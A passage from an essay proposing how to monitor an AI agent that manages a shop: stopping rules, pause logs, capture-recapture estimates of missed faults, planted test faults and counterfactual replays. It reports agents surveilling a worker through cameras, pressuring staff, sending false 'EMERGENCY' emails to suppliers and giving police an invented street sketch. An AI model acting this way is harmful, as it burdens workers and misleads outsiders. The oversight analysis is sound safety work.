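The shop's monitor should also have more power than a medical committee and be able to suspend the agent's authority over staff immediately. In a drug trial, an ethics board and a regulator can act if the sponsor ignores good advice, whereas a privately funded shop may have neither. The human manager would take over during a suspension, so suspending the agent by mistake would do little damage.

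### Stopping rules

Some harms have an obvious cause, so a single case is enough to act on. Others would sometimes happen anyway, so they show up only as a higher rate. The FDA makes this distinction for drugs, and it works for shops too. A schedule without a rest day plainly comes from the agent, while a worker may sleep badly or resign under any manager.

For harms with an obvious cause, the protocol could suspend the agent as soon as any of these happens:

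- An instruction injures someone, or would have done so if a worker had obeyed it.
- The agent schedules someone illegally and the shift goes ahead.
- The agent penalises a worker for pausing it or for leaving the trial.
- Two of the four staff withdraw, since the other two would then be under more pressure to stay.

Slower harms need a stopping rule that allows for chance. Suppose a worker has a "bad week" when their load score reaches a level it would reach in only one week in 20 under the human manager. Over ten weeks, four staff give 40 scores. If the trial stopped at the first bad week, it would have an 87 per cent chance of stopping even if the agent added no load.

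Requiring two bad weeks in a row from the same person would cut the chance of a false stop to about 8 per cent, assuming that one week doesn't affect the next. The monitor should still call that person after the first bad week. Two weeks under a human manager are too few to set the threshold precisely, so the monitor has to use some judgement. In medicine, the FDA considers it usually appropriate to require less proof of harm than of benefit before stopping a trial early.

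### Recording harm and pauses

In the shop, researchers would do better to ask everyone the same questions at fixed times than to wait for people to report harm, because workers often don't complain. The questions should cover messages outside working hours, missed rest days, reprimands and lost sleep.

They should also cover surveillance. PYMNTS's *Inside a Retail Store Run Entirely by AI* reports that Petersson himself used the word "dystopian" when Luna saw through the cameras that a worker was on a phone and tightened the rules. Other harms are easy to overlook because the shop keeps running. The day after opening, Luna lost the staff rota and emailed every employee to ask someone to come in, according to The Next Web. A sales report would not show how this affected anyone's day off. If the shop earns $5,000 and two workers lose a total of six rest days, the company should report both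 figures separately.

People outside the shop can be harmed too. The Next Web reports that the two visitors who couldn't pay while Luna was offline spent about two weeks emailing about two mugs, which arrived broken. In Stockholm, Mona sent suppliers emails headed "EMERGENCY" to correct its own orders, and gave the police a sketch of a street it had never seen. Willison objects that such people never opted in, and argues that a human should check any action that affects them. The protocol could require this check for messages to outsiders, while keeping the agent's original draft.

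Each pause gets its own entry in a log, whether or not the worker was right.

| What the log records | Example |
|---|---|
| Instruction | At 9:10 the agent tells staff to plug in six new lamps for the window |
| Doubt | One plug feels hot after five minutes |
| Response time | The human manager calls back after six minutes |
| Finding | The manufacturer has recalled the lamp, so the fault is real |
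| Restart | At 9:50 the manager cancels the instruction and approves a display without the lamps |

The log should also identify which part of the system sent the instruction, because faults may cluster in one part. Andon Labs' businesses, for example, each use a lead agent with sub-agents for purchasing, customer messages and logistics, according to Fortune. If response times rise from six minutes to forty, the company knows the channel is failing even if the number of pauses hasn't changed.

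Staff will also fix some faults without pausing anything. At the end of each shift, the app can prompt them to record in the log what they changed or ignored. The published log should leave out names.

### Estimating what staff miss

Suppose staff flag 30 instructions that turn out to be faulty. An auditor who hasn't seen their reports searches the agent's logs and finds 40, including 12 that the staff also flagged. Together they found 58 different faults, and the overlap can be used to estimate how many faults neither found.

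The auditor found 40 faults, including 12 of the 30 that staff found, or 40 per cent. If the auditor also found 40 per cent of all the faults, the total was 30 × 40 / 12 = 100. By that estimate, staff found about 30 per cent of the faults, and both staff and the auditor missed 42.

Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count animals. They mark and release the animals they catch, then check how many in a second catch have marks. *Acute hepatitis C infection among adults with HIV in the Netherlands* uses it to estimate how many cases two medical databases missed. The paper includes a correction that adds one to each of the three counts and subtracts one from the result, which gives about 97 faults in the shop. The usual margin of error puts the total between about 65 and 129, so the staff may have caught between 23 and 46 per cent of the faults.

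The estimate assumes that both lists cover the same set of faults and that someone can tell when two entries describe the same fault. Numbering the instructions largely meets these conditions. The lists must also be independent, so that a fault's presence on one doesn't change its chance of being on the other. If the auditor reads the pause log, or notices a gap in the orders where a hold took effect, they will find more of the faults that staff found, making the overlap too large and the estimated total too low. Someone should therefore remove all traces of pauses from the auditor's copy.

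Obvious faults cause the same error even if the staff and the auditor never communicate. Luna once ordered 1,000 toilet bowl covers for the staff bathroom, which anybody would notice, while a price that is 4 per cent too low might escape everyone. Suppose the shop really had 140 faults, 40 of them obvious and 100 subtle:

| | Real total | Staff find | Auditor finds | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
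| Obvious faults | 40 | 20 | 20 | 10 |
| Subtle faults | 100 | 10 | 20 | 2 |
| All faults | 140 | 30 | 40 | 12 |

The lists are the same as before, so the formula again gives 100, but there were 140 faults and staff caught only 21 per cent of them. Epidemiologists have the same difficulty with mild illness. *Improving estimates of pertussis burden in Ontario, Canada 2010–2017*, a study of whooping cough, used a method that estimates a minimum, with milder cases expected to be less likely to reach the records. The shop should likewise report its 100 as a probable minimum.

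The estimated total can also be too high. This happens when many faults are visible to only one side, which makes the overlap too small. For example, the logs don't record a bad smell, and a shop assistant can't see a biased pay formula. A third list, such as complaints from customers and suppliers, can help to check for errors in either direction. *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases*, a review of such estimates, recommends at least three sources, because two aren't enough to show whether they depend on each other.

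### When nobody pauses

If the agent sends 300 instructions and nobody pauses any of them, the company can be fairly confident that the true pause rate is below about 1 per cent. If the rate were 1 per cent, the chance of seeing no pauses would be only about 5 per cent (0.99 to the power of 300). A shortcut called the rule of three gives the same answer by dividing 3 by the number of instructions.

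This puts a limit on how often staff pause, but not on how often the agent is wrong. If staff pause half of all faulty instructions, a pause rate below 1 per cent implies a fault rate below about 2 per cent. If they are too afraid or too busy to pause any, every instruction could be faulty. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide to medical evidence, similarly advises that when a drug trial reports no side effects, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked for them.

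The same arithmetic limits what the whole trial can prove about safety. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* gives an exact formula for small groups. If the agent seriously harms none of the four staff, the risk to each worker in a similar trial could still be as high as 53 per cent. Although a trial this small can reveal that an agent is harmful, it can't establish that one is safe enough to manage fifty shops.

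### Planted faults

The company could also test staff by sending instructions it knows are wrong. If it plants ten faults and staff catch four, their detection rate for those faults is 40 per cent. This estimate doesn't depend on how good the auditor is, but with only ten tests the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 12 to 74 per cent. It also applies only to faults like the planted ones, which may be easier to spot than real ones. The statistician should leave the planted faults out of both lists when estimating the total number of real faults.

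Airports already test their security screeners during normal work. Their X-ray machines can insert an image of a weapon into the scan of a real bag, and the screener learns it was a test after she responds. She knows such tests are part of the job, and checking bags is her main task. But a shop assistant has customers to serve, so each test takes time from her other work and may embarrass her in front of them. Tests may also lead her to ignore the next real fault because she assumes it is a test.

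Deception is worse if the test concerns something the worker cares about. In December 2020, the internet company GoDaddy emailed its staff about a $650 holiday bonus to see who would fall for a fraudulent message. There was no bonus, and the company later apologised. It may have learned who would click on a link, but it exploited its employees' hope of extra money during the pandemic.

The shop can avoid most of this by telling staff beforehand that tests will happen, without saying when. The monitor approves each test and checks that it can't harm anybody if the worker misses it. For example, the agent could tell her to price a $90 lamp at $9, while the till blocks the sale at that price. No test should involve her pay, her schedule, her health or another person's safety. She should learn about each test before her shift ends, and nobody should use the result to judge her individually. If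 staff find the tests stressful, the company should drop them, because the audit can supply much of the same information.

### Does intervention spoil the experiment?

Andon Labs wants to find out how much autonomy an AI can responsibly hold, according to its founders' blog post quoted by Observer. The company might object that if staff can intervene whenever they like, the experiment measures the agent and the staff together. If a shop stays open because baristas keep correcting the bread order, we learn little about whether the agent could run it alone.

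The objection is correct about the measurement, but the remedy is to record interventions rather than discourage them. For years, California required companies testing self-driving cars to report how often the safety driver had to take over. Drivers were still expected to prevent collisions, even if taking over made the results less clean. A cautious driver takes over more often than a relaxed one, and the shop's record of interventions would have the same weakness. The finding in each pause log entry helps by separating necessary interventions from mistaken ones.

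When a worker pauses an instruction, the company can save the agent's state and run a copy with no record of the pause. The copy's messages aren't delivered, so it can't harm anyone. It may go ahead with the instruction or correct itself an hour later. Its next decision should be a fairly good guide to what the real agent would have done, particularly if the company runs the copy several times. For later decisions, someone has to invent the replies from suppliers and customers, so the results become less reliable with each step.

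Suppose staff stop 30 faulty instructions, and the copy corrects six of them by itself before they do damage. The other 24 would have cost the shop an average of $200 each, or $4,800 in total. If the shop lost $6,000 with its staff's help, it would have lost about $10,800 without it, leaving aside the cost of the pauses. The company should publish both figures, and give a range for the second because part of it is simulated.

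The company can also agree with staff to leave some harmless faults uncorrected. If the agent orders too many napkins, a worker can flag the order without stopping it. The company then bears the whole cost and sees whether the agent notices and corrects its own mistake.

The record should also include the experimenters' own interventions. The Next Web observes that every important decision Luna had made followed a human prompt. A report of the results with and without intervention would therefore list the dismissal at Andon Market as a result with intervention and the verbal warning that Luna first proposed as a result without it, and would quote the lab's leading question beside them.
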